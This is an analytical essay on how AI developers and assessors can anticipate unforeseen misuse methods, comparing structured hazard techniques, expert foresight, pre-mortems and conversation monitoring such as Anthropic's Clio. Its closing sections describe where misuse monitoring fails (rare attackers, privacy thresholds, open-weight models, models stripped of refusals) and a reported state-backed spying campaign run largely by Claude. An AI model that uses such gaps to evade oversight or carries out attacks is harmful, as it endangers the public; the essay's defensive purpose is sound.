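Other methods start with the harm and work backward. To draw a fishbone diagram, a group writes the harm at the head of a fish and adds a bone for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people or management. It then keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives an example from aviation in which the harm is a failed tyre, one cause is mismatched tyres, and the tyres are mismatched because somebody replaced an old one with a newer version. If the group forgets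 a category, it misses all the causes in that category. Koessler and Schuett add that asking "why?" doesn't always produce new ideas about problems that people have already considered at length. Specialists in AI misuse have already given its problems that kind of attention, so the method may give them few new ideas.

A fault tree also works backward, but connects the causes with "and" and "or". Suppose that harm H requires two resources, X and Y, and the assessors know two ways of getting each:

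H = (X1 or X2) and (Y1 or Y2)

This gives four routes to H. If the assessors have missed a third way of getting Y, there are two more routes, but a safeguard that reliably blocks both X1 and X2 still stops all six. If they have missed a third way of getting X, the same safeguard leaves two routes open. A safeguard chosen using the tree can therefore stop some unlisted methods, provided that H requires X and the list of ways to get X is complete. Assessors should check these two claims more carefully than anything else in the tree.

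Koessler and Schuett reviewed techniques like these for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They started from an international standard and from practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than 100 techniques, and selected ten, which do not include HAZOP, SWIFT or fault trees. They classed HAZOP and fault trees as hardware techniques that may be too simple for risks with many interacting causes. They preferred fishbone diagrams to SWIFT partly because the diagrams leave participants more freedom. That freedom also has a drawback for finding unlisted methods, because a guideword makes people consider a question they would not have chosen.

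They strongly recommend taxonomies, which sort risks into categories and can expose gaps. Any one taxonomy will most likely miss some risks, so they want companies to keep at least two complementary ones for catastrophic risks and review them every few months. They also caution that any technique can create a "false sense of security" if the people using it lack the right training. Taxonomies are especially prone to this, because a fully filled-in table looks complete even when it lacks the right categories.

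### Morphological analysis

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine. Assessors describe a problem by a few attributes, list the possible values of each, and consider every combination. The example below applies the method to AI misuse, using an invented number of values for each attribute.

| Attribute | Number of values | What the values distinguish |
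|---|---|---|
| Actor | 5 | Who attacks, from one person to a state |
| Access to AI | 4 | The terms on which the actor can use a model |
| Missing resource | 6 | What the actor lacks, such as money or expertise |
| Stage assisted | 4 | Where in the attempt AI helps |
| System harmed | 5 | What the attack damages |

Taking one value of each attribute gives 5 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 combinations. At ten minutes each, the assessors would need 400 hours to discuss them all. They can save most of this time by judging pairs of values instead, asking only whether the two can occur together. There are 24 values in total, and the number of pairs from different attributes is

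(24² − 5² − 4² − 6² − 4² − 5²) / 2 = 229

Checking every pair takes about 38 hours at ten minutes each. When the assessors rule out a pair, they also rule out every combination that contains it. For instance, if one type of actor could never have one kind of access, 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations are eliminated. The list shrinks quickly because each combination contains ten pairs. If the impossible pairs are scattered at random, ruling out a tenth of all pairs leaves about 800 combinations, and ruling out three-tenths leaves about 60.

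With this shortcut, each pair wrongly ruled out eliminates 80 to 150 combinations. AI makes such mistakes more likely. An actor who lacks a certain resource may be unable to carry out a successful attack until they get access to a capable model, and an assessor who looks only at the actor and the missing resource doesn't take that access into account. However, the assessors also have a record of 229 separate judgements, so when a new model appears, they can revisit only the ones that depended on expertise being scarce.

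The remaining combinations give the assessors a list of places to look, including some that nobody would have chosen, rather than a list of attack methods. One combination might be "a small group with public access to a model, lacking expertise, gets help with planning and damages system 3", and somebody still has to work out whether there is any way to do that.

The assessors can also leave something out of the table itself. If they overlook a seventh kind of missing resource, the full table has 2,800 combinations and theirs lacks 400, or one in seven. Overlooking a whole attribute is worse. If they forget to ask whether the harm appears within hours, over months or over years, each of their 2,400 combinations stands for three different scenarios, and the full table has 7,200. If they had sudden attacks in mind throughout, they have examined only a third of the possibilities. This matters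 if the defences depend on speed, because a hospital's plan for a sudden rush of patients is little help against harm that builds up over years.

The table itself does not show whether an attribute is missing, but assessors can look for signs of one by sorting known cases into the table. If two cases share a cell but need different defences, they must differ in an attribute that the table leaves out. Adding the speed of the harm as an attribute would require 24 × 3 = 72 more judgements about pairs.

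Many companies already use a very small version of this method, the scenario matrix. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, planners choose the two most important driving forces, give each two values and write a story for each of the four combinations. With only two forces, the scenarios depend almost entirely on which ones the planners choose, and Koessler and Schuett note that the technique includes no guidance on choosing them.

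### Overlapping views and inverted questions

The five attributes above form a single description of the problem, chosen by one group. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer, thought that no single description of a large system could show all its risks, so in 1981 he introduced hierarchical holographic modelling. Assessors break the same system down several times, each from a different point of view. An AI model might be broken down by type of user, by stage of the model's life, by the institution responsible for each safeguard, and by the services that society depends on. Under every heading, the assessors list what could go wrong, and then they merge the lists.

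The views overlap on purpose, so that a risk hidden in one may be obvious in another. People who sort attacks by weapon might never think of method D, while people who go through the institutions might notice that nobody is responsible for the weakness D relies on. If each of four views has an independent 50% chance of missing D, all four miss it only about 6% of the time. But if the same people draw up all four views and don't know the relevant facts, the chance that all four miss it could stay close to 50%. A developer that uses this method therefore gains more by giving each view to a different team than by adding a fifth view.

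Hierarchical holographic modelling can easily produce hundreds of entries, too many to study in detail, so assessors have to filter them. They are most likely to lose an unforeseen method at this stage, because unfamiliar scenarios tend to look less likely than familiar ones. A team that has to discard nine entries in ten may discard a scenario only because it is unfamiliar.

In anticipatory failure determination, the technique Kaplan described for deliberate attacks, assessors ask how they would cause a particular failure. They list what the failure would require, then check whether the system and its surroundings already contain all of it. If so, the failure is possible, even if it has never happened. Finally, they ask which requirement they could remove.

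Advocates of the technique argue that people who designed a system find it hard to believe that it will fail, and that giving them an inventor's task overcomes this. The argument is plausible, and the pre-mortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed, relies on a similar idea. Participants can still produce only the scenarios they are able to invent, and they may favour elaborate schemes that no real attacker would bother with. For mass-casualty attacks, a team that followed all the steps would produce the information it wants to keep from attackers. So it would have to stop at the level of resources, asking whether the conditions for an attack exist without working out how to carry it out.

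### Three adaptations to AI

In 2025, three papers proposed structured methods for analysing risks from AI. The most extensive is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025). They consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and propose sampling them systematically using a method they call aspect-oriented hazard analysis.

Assessors work through a taxonomy with four top-level categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings that allow it to act) and the areas of life where harm could occur. The taxonomy has five levels, and the lowest contains individual hazards. For each aspect of the system, assessors carry out up to three analyses:

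- In bottleneck analysis, they hold everything else fixed and ask what would become possible if this one aspect reached its highest plausible level.
- In competence-incompetence analysis, they consider harm from the system doing something dangerous well, from its doing something useful badly, and from mixtures of the two.
- In aspect interaction analysis, they look for dangers that arise only when two aspects come together.

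They then trace a path from the system to the harm, working forward from capabilities and backward from outcomes. They rate each scenario's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, not a sum, so an omitted scenario changes a group's result only if it has a higher risk level than every scenario listed there.

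The analysis of interactions can miss attack methods that depend on three or more aspects together. Assessors can feasibly examine every pair, but larger combinations multiply quickly. With 40 aspects (an invented number), there are 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise assessors to cover the larger sets by collecting known and newly imagined threats instead of examining every set. Yet their example of a dangerous combination has three parts: advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. They say that no two of these would be enough for the attack planning they have in mind. The systematic part of the method would therefore miss such a danger unless someone thought of it independently.

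The lowest levels of the taxonomy also draw on published examples and existing databases of AI risks. Assessors must add hazards specific to the system they are studying. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people may anchor on the categories and examples they are given. They expect the approach to help most with risks that people understand but have overlooked, and with risks that people are aware of but don't yet understand. They don't claim that it deals fully with risks nobody is aware of. If specialists take part, the approach could well reveal an attack method that some of them know about but the assessors don't.

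In 2025 the method was an early version of a spreadsheet that users had only begun to test. Expert reviewers liked how it breaks down scenarios and thought it promising for finding combinations of capabilities that get around ordinary controls. Wisakanto and colleagues present the spreadsheet as a basis for future studies of how many hazards assessors cover, so the claim of broader coverage currently rests on its design. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, calls the approach "robust and defensible", also because of its structure.

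*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) adopts an existing method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). STPA's developers wanted to catch accidents in which no component breaks. Koessler and Schuett describe an aviation example in which the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero during braking, misleading both automatic brake controllers at once.

An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next it draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, by which actions and with what feedback. For every control action, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe: nobody takes it, somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the team looks for reasons why each of these might happen. For example, a reviewer might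 fail to suspend a dangerous account because two teams each believe that the other is dealing with it.

Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. The danger in that case is that the agent itself leaks sensitive data, which is a problem of misalignment rather than misuse. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but the study does not show that a group working without STPA did miss them. Mylius recommends STPA as a check on existing practices, such as capability thresholds and model evaluations, and suggests that language models could do more of the work if the procedure is systematic. Language models could fill in the long tables, but a model that has learned about threats from published lists may well have the same gaps as those lists.

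STPA can miss misuse that extends beyond the boundary of its diagram. According to Koessler and Schuett, the system under study may include only parts over which the organisation has some control. An attacker who combines the developer's model with another company's product is partly outside the diagram, and one who uses only the other company's product is entirely outside it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives the values assigned to CBRN attacks.

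| Dimension | Possible values | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent, or several that interact | One agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascading effects | Direct chain |
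| Reach | Mainly those involved in the activity, or outsiders too | Those involved |
| Order | First effects, or effects of those effects | First effects |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Most victims of a CBRN attack would have no part in the activity that caused it, so its reach should arguably include outsiders. Chin links each value to particular ways of managing the risk, so two assessors who describe the same attack differently will consider different measures.

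The dimensions allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations, of which 48 involve intentional harm with a model that succeeds. Chin uses the dimensions to describe six risks that the literature already discusses widely, among them CBRN attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. A pathway model for each risk traces the steps from a hazard, such as an AI model's capability, through an event to the harm. These pathways add detail to existing entries on a threat list. To look for new risks, assessors could treat the unused combinations as prompts, for instance by asking what a deliberate attack would look like if several AI agents interacted and the harm spread through feedback. Chin remarks that, as of September 2025, there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons.

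### Classifying by what is vulnerable

Most threat lists sort attacks by weapon. Analysts can instead sort them by the systems people depend on, such as food supply or communications, and ask how each system could fail. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed classifying global catastrophic risks by the critical system affected, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it.

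Koessler and Schuett used this classification to look for risks from AI. They report that Avin and colleagues had mentioned only weaponisation in connection with AI, and they found other plausible combinations. In one, people trust machines too much and let food supply chains rely completely on AI, and the supply chains then break down. This is one of the few cases in which a structured method demonstrably produced something that an earlier list lacked. However, the scenario is an accident rather than deliberate misuse, and it's hard to know whether food specialists would have thought of it without a classification.

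In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas distinguished hazards, which directly cause a catastrophe, from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let a hazard do so much damage, and from exposure, which determines whether the two meet. They argued that researchers concentrate too much on hazards and so neglect catastrophes that build up from several unremarkable problems.

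This way of classifying is useful to an assessor of AI misuse because many attack methods may depend on one weakness. For example, if a service relies on a single supplier, three different methods might all work by disrupting that supplier. Someone listing weapons might find two of the methods and miss the third. Someone studying the service would notice its reliance on the supplier and could recommend adding a second one without thinking of any of the methods. The people who run the service probably know about the weakness already, and classifying this way gives assessors a reason to ask them.

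Looking for weaknesses in large systems works less well for attacks that injure people directly, since they don't need to disable any system. It also doesn't show where an attacker would use AI, so a developer would learn little about which abilities to test. Almost every large system has weaknesses, so assessors still have to decide which ones matter. When nobody can estimate how likely an attack is, Koessler and Schuett suggest ranking risks by their consequences and by vulnerability, which depends largely on how well existing controls work. Assessors then don't need a probability for each method, but they still have to judge how well the controls would work against an attack they haven't seen.

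### Do structured methods find more?

The case for all these methods is that they find things unaided experts would miss. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, and there is little evidence on whether they work. The inventors of STPA say studies have shown that it identifies more causes than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that this advantage is contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones.

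Studies in safety engineering have found advantages for both STPA and older techniques. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied STPA to a collision-avoidance system for cars, along with failure mode and effects analysis, an older technique that asks how each component could fail. The two methods found almost all the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and the older technique found more component failures. In an experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis to three systems. STPA covered more distinct safety requirements but took beginners more time.

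Computer security is a closer parallel, because it involves an attacker. Students in Opdahl and Sindre (2009) found more threats with attack trees, which are fault trees for an attacker's goal, than with diagrams of how someone could misuse a system. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) studied 57 students who used STRIDE, a Microsoft method that goes through six kinds of security threat. Most of the threats they reported were valid, but on average they overlooked more than half of the threats present, even though they went through every category. The students were not experienced analysts, but the software they studied had a written design, which makes the task easier than listing the misuses of a general-purpose model.

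These studies mostly compare structured methods with one another, or with a reference list, so they do not show how unaided experts would have done. There seems to be no comparable trial for catastrophic misuse of AI. The choice of unaided group would matter in such a trial, because psychologists have found repeatedly since the 1950s that people who think alone and then pool their ideas produce more ideas than the same number of people brainstorming together. A structured workshop could therefore do better than an ordinary meeting but no better than ten experts writing separate lists.

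Researchers could test structured methods fairly on ordinary misuse, such as fraud, without collecting any dangerous information. They would give two similar teams the same number of hours, let one use a structured method and the other work as it liked, and store both lists. A year later, they would check the lists against the kinds of misuse that had since appeared. Suppose 20 new kinds had appeared, and the structured team had listed 11 of them and the unaided team 9, with 6 on both lists. The structured method would have done better, but a developer that used it alone would have missed three kinds that the other team found. The two lists together would have covered 14 of the 20.

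## Expert foresight and monitoring of actual use

In that invented trial, six of the 20 new kinds of misuse were on neither list. To find them, assessors would have needed people who knew something neither team did, or evidence from attackers who had already begun. Such knowledge or evidence helps only if somebody acts on it, as the US government learned on September 11, 2001.

### What officials had foreseen before September 11

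The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report blamed the US government for failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It also found that several people had considered before the attacks that terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon, although the famous phrase "failure of imagination" suggests that nobody had. The North American air defence command had run exercises with hijacked planes arriving from abroad. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, chaired an exercise in which terrorists flew a plane full of explosives toward Washington. He told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings.

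The Federal Aviation Administration came closest to foreseeing the September 11 attacks. In August 1999 its intelligence office listed a few ways Osama bin Laden's organisation might hijack a plane, including a suicide hijacking. The analysts judged that method unlikely because they assumed the hijackers would want to negotiate for the release of prisoners, which they couldn't do if they were dead.

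According to an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, senior officials were also so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the idea that a group like al-Qaeda could be a real threat.

More usefully, the Commission argued that once somebody has imagined an attack, analysts should work out what signs would precede it, ask intelligence agencies to look for those signs, and strengthen the defences. It criticised the CIA's Counterterrorist Center for doing none of this for attacks by aircraft. So when an FBI agent in Arizona reported in July 2001 that possible extremists were taking flying lessons, intelligence agencies were not looking for such information.

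The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Some agencies had already started. Within days of the attacks, the CIA set up its Red Cell, a small group of analysts told to challenge the agency's usual thinking. The Department of Homeland Security later ran a programme that asked outsiders, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to imagine attacks. In 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to have a process for this kind of alternative analysis.

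It is hard to tell whether red cells work, because most of what they write is secret and nobody has published a comparison of their scenarios with later attacks. Such a comparison would also need to count the scenarios that never happened. Suppose a red cell writes 200 scenarios and one of them comes true. People will say that the government was warned, even though officials had no reason beforehand to pick that scenario over the other 199.

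Officials would therefore like to know which scenarios are likely. In *Rare Events* (2009), a report for the Department of Defense, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, studied extreme events such as terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events which have never occurred, so decision-makers can't rely on one. Rare attacks also depend on human behaviour, which is harder to predict than physical systems. JASON advised researchers to work on smaller parts of the problem that they could define and test.

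Nobody can check a forecast of the first AI-enabled mass-casualty attack by an unlisted method, but a developer can test whether its reviewers notice a suspicious conversation planted by colleagues, or whether an expert's warning reaches someone with the authority to delay a release. Testing whether warnings get through addresses the failure of 2001 more directly than listing more scenarios would.

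Specialists had been warning about the general danger of terrorists using AI since at least 2018, as the terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke point out. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) applied the Commission's phrase to AI and drones on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, when both technologies were already familiar. But it took interviews in Nigeria to find out how a particular group, Boko Haram, was using AI.

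### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a more orderly way of asking experts what is coming. It often uses a version of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War to keep senior or talkative people from dominating a group. Each participant submits a few issues, and everyone scores the whole list anonymously. The organisers drop the lowest-scoring issues, and the group discusses the rest before scoring them again, still anonymously.

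Bonnie Wintle and colleagues used this approach in a scan of biological engineering published in 2017. They narrowed 70 issues to 20, each of which had to be emerging, have potential global impact and be relatively unknown outside the field. A second scan in 2020 drew on a larger and more international group of 38 participants and also ended with 20 issues. These ranged from the regulation of genomic data to crops for a changing climate, and only some concerned deliberate harm.

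Horizon scanning requires issues to be little known, so it is suited to finding methods that specialists know about and assessors don't. But averaging the experts' scores pushes those methods down the ranking. In an invented example, 20 experts score two issues from 0 to 1,000. Everyone gives the familiar method C a 400. One specialist gives method D a 900, and the other 19, who have never heard of it, give it 100. D averages 140 and ranks below C.

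| | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the first round | 400 | 140 |
| Average if the specialist then persuades nine others to give 900 | 400 | 500 |

If the organisers cut the list after the first round, D disappears before the specialist can explain it. They could avoid this by letting every participant carry one issue through to the discussion regardless of its score. They could also keep the dropped issues on file and reread them once a year. The 2017 scan dropped 50, and rereading that many short descriptions takes little time.

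The longest-running check of accuracy comes from conservation. William Sutherland, who also took part in the 2017 scan, and his colleagues reviewed the 15 topics in their first annual conservation scan, from 2009, after ten years. They judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a good result, though the reviewers included people who had chosen the topics. It measures how many of the listed topics mattered, and a scan could score perfectly on that while missing the most important development of the decade. To estimate completeness, someone would have to list the developments that mattered most to conservation between 2009 and 2019, without looking at the scan, and then count how many were on it.

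### The warning about mirror life

Specialists have recognised at least one new class of biological threat, mirror life, well before it was feasible. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. Some laboratories had been working toward a mirror cell for scientific reasons. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could pose an unprecedented danger to people, animals and plants, and published an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. They thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

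The group combined people who rarely work together. Synthetic biologists knew how close anyone was to building a mirror cell, while immunologists and ecologists could judge what might happen if one escaped. A list written by any one of these professions could easily have omitted the threat. Some signatories had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, and one of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her work toward doing so.

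*Wired* magazine had already raised the possibility of a disaster in 2010, in an article about the same line of research. For the next 14 years, until 2024, there was a published warning but no assessment detailed enough to change what scientists did. The history of the suicide hijacking is similar, except that here the experts had time to return to the idea.

In 2025, scientists, funders and policy specialists discussed mirror life at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester. Few defended making a mirror bacterium, but participants disagreed about which earlier steps should stop, because mirror-image molecules also have uses in medicine. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among the dangers in its annual Doomsday Clock statement and complained that there was still no international plan for dealing with it.

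Foresight worked well here partly because conditions were favourable. The research needed years of work by a few laboratories, whose scientists published their plans and had no wish to hurt anyone. The people most likely to create the danger could therefore take part in the discussion. An attacker who uses an AI model to find a new method won't publish a research plan, and the warning time might be only months. The case is good evidence that specialists from several fields can together identify an overlooked threat, but weaker evidence that they will do so in time when somebody is hiding it.

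### A pre-mortem of an AI-enabled attack

On October 15, 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by the computer scientist Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich, who conducted the Boko Haram interviews, and others. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) use current evidence to ask how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such event.

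Casper explained the definition in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A terrorist attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The researchers borrowed these thresholds from AI laws, and the figures match those in California's SB 53. The researchers expect the attack to involve biology, chemistry or cyber operations, the areas that developers and government institutes worry about most. They also expect the attackers to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

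The second prediction follows from what developers can control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit what the model learns about dangerous subjects, train it to refuse harmful requests, check inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures together make a model very secure, though not perfectly so, and that developers who apply only some of them create much of the risk. With open-weight models, most of these measures are unavailable or other people can remove them. He counts about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have modified to no longer refuse harmful requests.

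Casper is less precise about timing. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but says it's hard to point to a date. His most testable prediction is that an open model will match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026, because open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones. That trend is in general capabilities, and the gap in cyber abilities could be larger or smaller.

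Nine falsifiable predictions are more useful than a warning that something terrible might happen. If the predictions were independent and each had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting at least eight right by luck would be 10 in 512, or about 2%, so a score that high would be evidence of foresight even from one event. But the predictions are probably linked. If the attackers used an open model, for instance, several other facts about the attack would follow, so one lucky guess could lead to several correct predictions.

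The exercise is limited as a search for unlisted methods because its nine predictions concern only biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An attack that killed 60 people with conventional weapons would also exceed the threshold. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that frontier model developers should address conventional attacks in advance too, because small gains build on one another. Fighters who learn to use captured weapons can win more battles and capture more weapons, which they can then ask AI about.

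Other specialists doubt that a dramatic first event is the right thing to imagine. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds little evidence that AI greatly improves terrorists' operations, and warns that worst-case speculation has shaped many of the expected threats. The known cases mostly fit this view. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* begins with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. But a record of only small attacks is little evidence against a future large one, because the record would look the same until the first large attack happened.

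The pre-mortem's method also has an advantage that doesn't depend on its choice of domains. The researchers ask which institutions made mistakes, so they can find faults that matter for unlisted attack methods without having to imagine those methods. For example, a developer that fails to watch for suspicious users makes attacks by unlisted methods easier as well as attacks by listed ones.

### Separating the story from the price

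In a pre-mortem, the same people usually invent a scenario and judge how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving these jobs to different groups. One group writes detailed narratives of catastrophes, including what causes each event and what might limit the harm. Insurance underwriters then estimate each event's probability and cost. Decision-makers receive summary statistics, and the cycle starts again.

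The proposal has a precedent in terrorism insurance. After September 11, insurers had no useful record of losses for pricing another large attack, and AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* compares them to anyone trying to insure AI risks now. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, the government gives insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack, and they must work out what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

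Carpenter and colleagues describe the losses with a standard insurance model. If N(t) events happen in t years and event i causes a loss of Zᵢ, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If events arrive at a steady average rate λ, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on when it happens, the expected total loss over time t is λ × t × (average loss). For example, an event with a 1% chance each year and an average of 500 deaths adds 5 expected deaths a year. Nobody can estimate the average loss without some idea of what the event would be.

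They therefore divide possible catastrophes into events already observed, events somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and events nobody has imagined. Each round of writing and pricing moves some events from the last group to the middle one. This could affect the four methods as follows.

| Method | Status | Expected deaths a year (invented) | Counted from history alone | Counted after one round | Counted after D is imagined |
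|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Observed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Imagined | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Imagined | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | Not imagined at first | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 15 | 4 | 9 | 15 |

Analysts who count only what has happened are using the first of these totals. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to judge future risks only by past experience. Each round should improve the estimate, but the analysts don't know the total is 15, so they can't tell whether to stop after one round or ten.

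In their mathematical model, it is better to keep the writers and the underwriters independent. This also makes practical sense, because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story are likely to find it believable. In the fault-tree research, describing a possibility in more detail raised the probability that people gave it. If the underwriters chose the stories, they might prefer events resembling ones they already know how to price. Carpenter and colleagues add that the process can reduce exaggerated fears, because writing out a frightening idea in full may show that it needs an implausible series of events.

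The precedent covers only the easier part of the underwriters' job, which is estimating costs. In the terrorism exercise, the government asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened, and they can answer from what they know about buildings and workers. Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability, and JASON's objection applies fully to that number because nobody can validate it. A decision-maker could still use the costs alone to see which events would overwhelm hospitals or bankrupt a company. Detailed narratives of mass-casualty attacks are also sensitive, so the groups would need to control who reads them.

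### Looking for new misuse in conversations

Developers have a source of evidence that the analysts of 2001 lacked, because they can see how people use their products. Most monitoring relies on classifiers for particular kinds of dangerous request, so it starts from the threat list. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that works without preset categories:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user wants done.
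2. A program converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones together.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which people can explore.

Clio's groups don't have to be chosen beforehand, so a new one appears if many people begin to use a model for something unexpected. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were coordinating to produce spam, in conversations that looked unremarkable individually. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. The test addresses the sort of small, testable question that JASON recommended, but common topics are much easier to recover than a rare attack.

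Anthropic extended the idea in February 2025 to models that operate a computer for the user. A language model summarises each interaction, then summarises groups of those summaries, so a reviewer can notice a harmful pattern that isn't visible in any one action. The method can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody described in advance, if the summaries keep the relevant details.

Catastrophic misuse is hard to monitor mainly because it is rare. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a month with a model, and ten of them concern method D (all numbers are invented). A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the system examines every conversation but protects privacy by hiding any group with fewer than 50 users, D stays hidden. Anthropic could relax that rule for investigations with restricted access, but a program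 that catches nine of the ten conversations and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would give reviewers about 10,000 false alarms along with the nine real cases.

Clustering is therefore good at finding new kinds of fraud or spam, which thousands of people attempt, and much worse at finding a single careful group. Developers can improve their chances of finding such a group by examining the pattern of one user's conversations over months, as Casper recommends, but reviewers still have to recognise the threat in those conversations. Homeland Security Newswire reports that one use of AI described in the Boko Haram interviews was learning to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles. A reviewer who read those conversations would probably have taken the user for a motorcycle enthusiast.

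### Threat reports and incident sharing

Developers publish some of what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The targets and techniques were familiar to security specialists, but the amount of work the AI did without a person directing each step was new. An assessor who had ruled out a large campaign because attackers lacked skilled staff would have had to reconsider. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support biological weapons is also useful because it concerns a kind of user rather than a new category of weapon.

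Readers can't learn from these reports how common misuse is. Developers choose which cases to describe and may prefer those in which their own monitoring succeeded, and readers don't know how many cases they left out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, recommends examining companies' safety publications as rigorously as any other interested party's account of itself, and that advice applies to threat reports too.

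The study also calls for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, as in aviation and nuclear safety. It recommends that investigators search open sources for warning signs, since unusual activity may be visible from outside a company. The study is about loss of control, but the case for reporting is at least as strong for misuse, because an attacker blocked by one developer can go to another.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and other aviation staff can report dangerous situations, generally without being punished for honest mistakes. These reports include near misses, so investigators have far more cases to learn from than crashes alone would provide. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying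 capabilities. The agreement is voluntary, and outsiders can't see what the members exchange.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. For misuse, this mainly means harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The duty therefore does not cover useful evidence from failed attempts, which cause no harm, or from attacks by method D under close human direction, which the definition of catastrophic risk excludes. A reporting rule meant to reveal unlisted threats would need a broader trigger, such as any serious attempt to use a model to kill people.

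### What monitoring cannot see

The value of all this evidence depends on where the attacker uses AI.

| Where the attacker uses AI | Who could notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One account with one developer | The developer | Reviewing a user's conversations together |
| Several developers' services | Each developer sees only a part | Sharing information between developers |
| An organisation whose conversations the developer has agreed not to keep | The organisation | Checks within the organisation |
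| An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer | No developer | Tips, purchases and ordinary police work |

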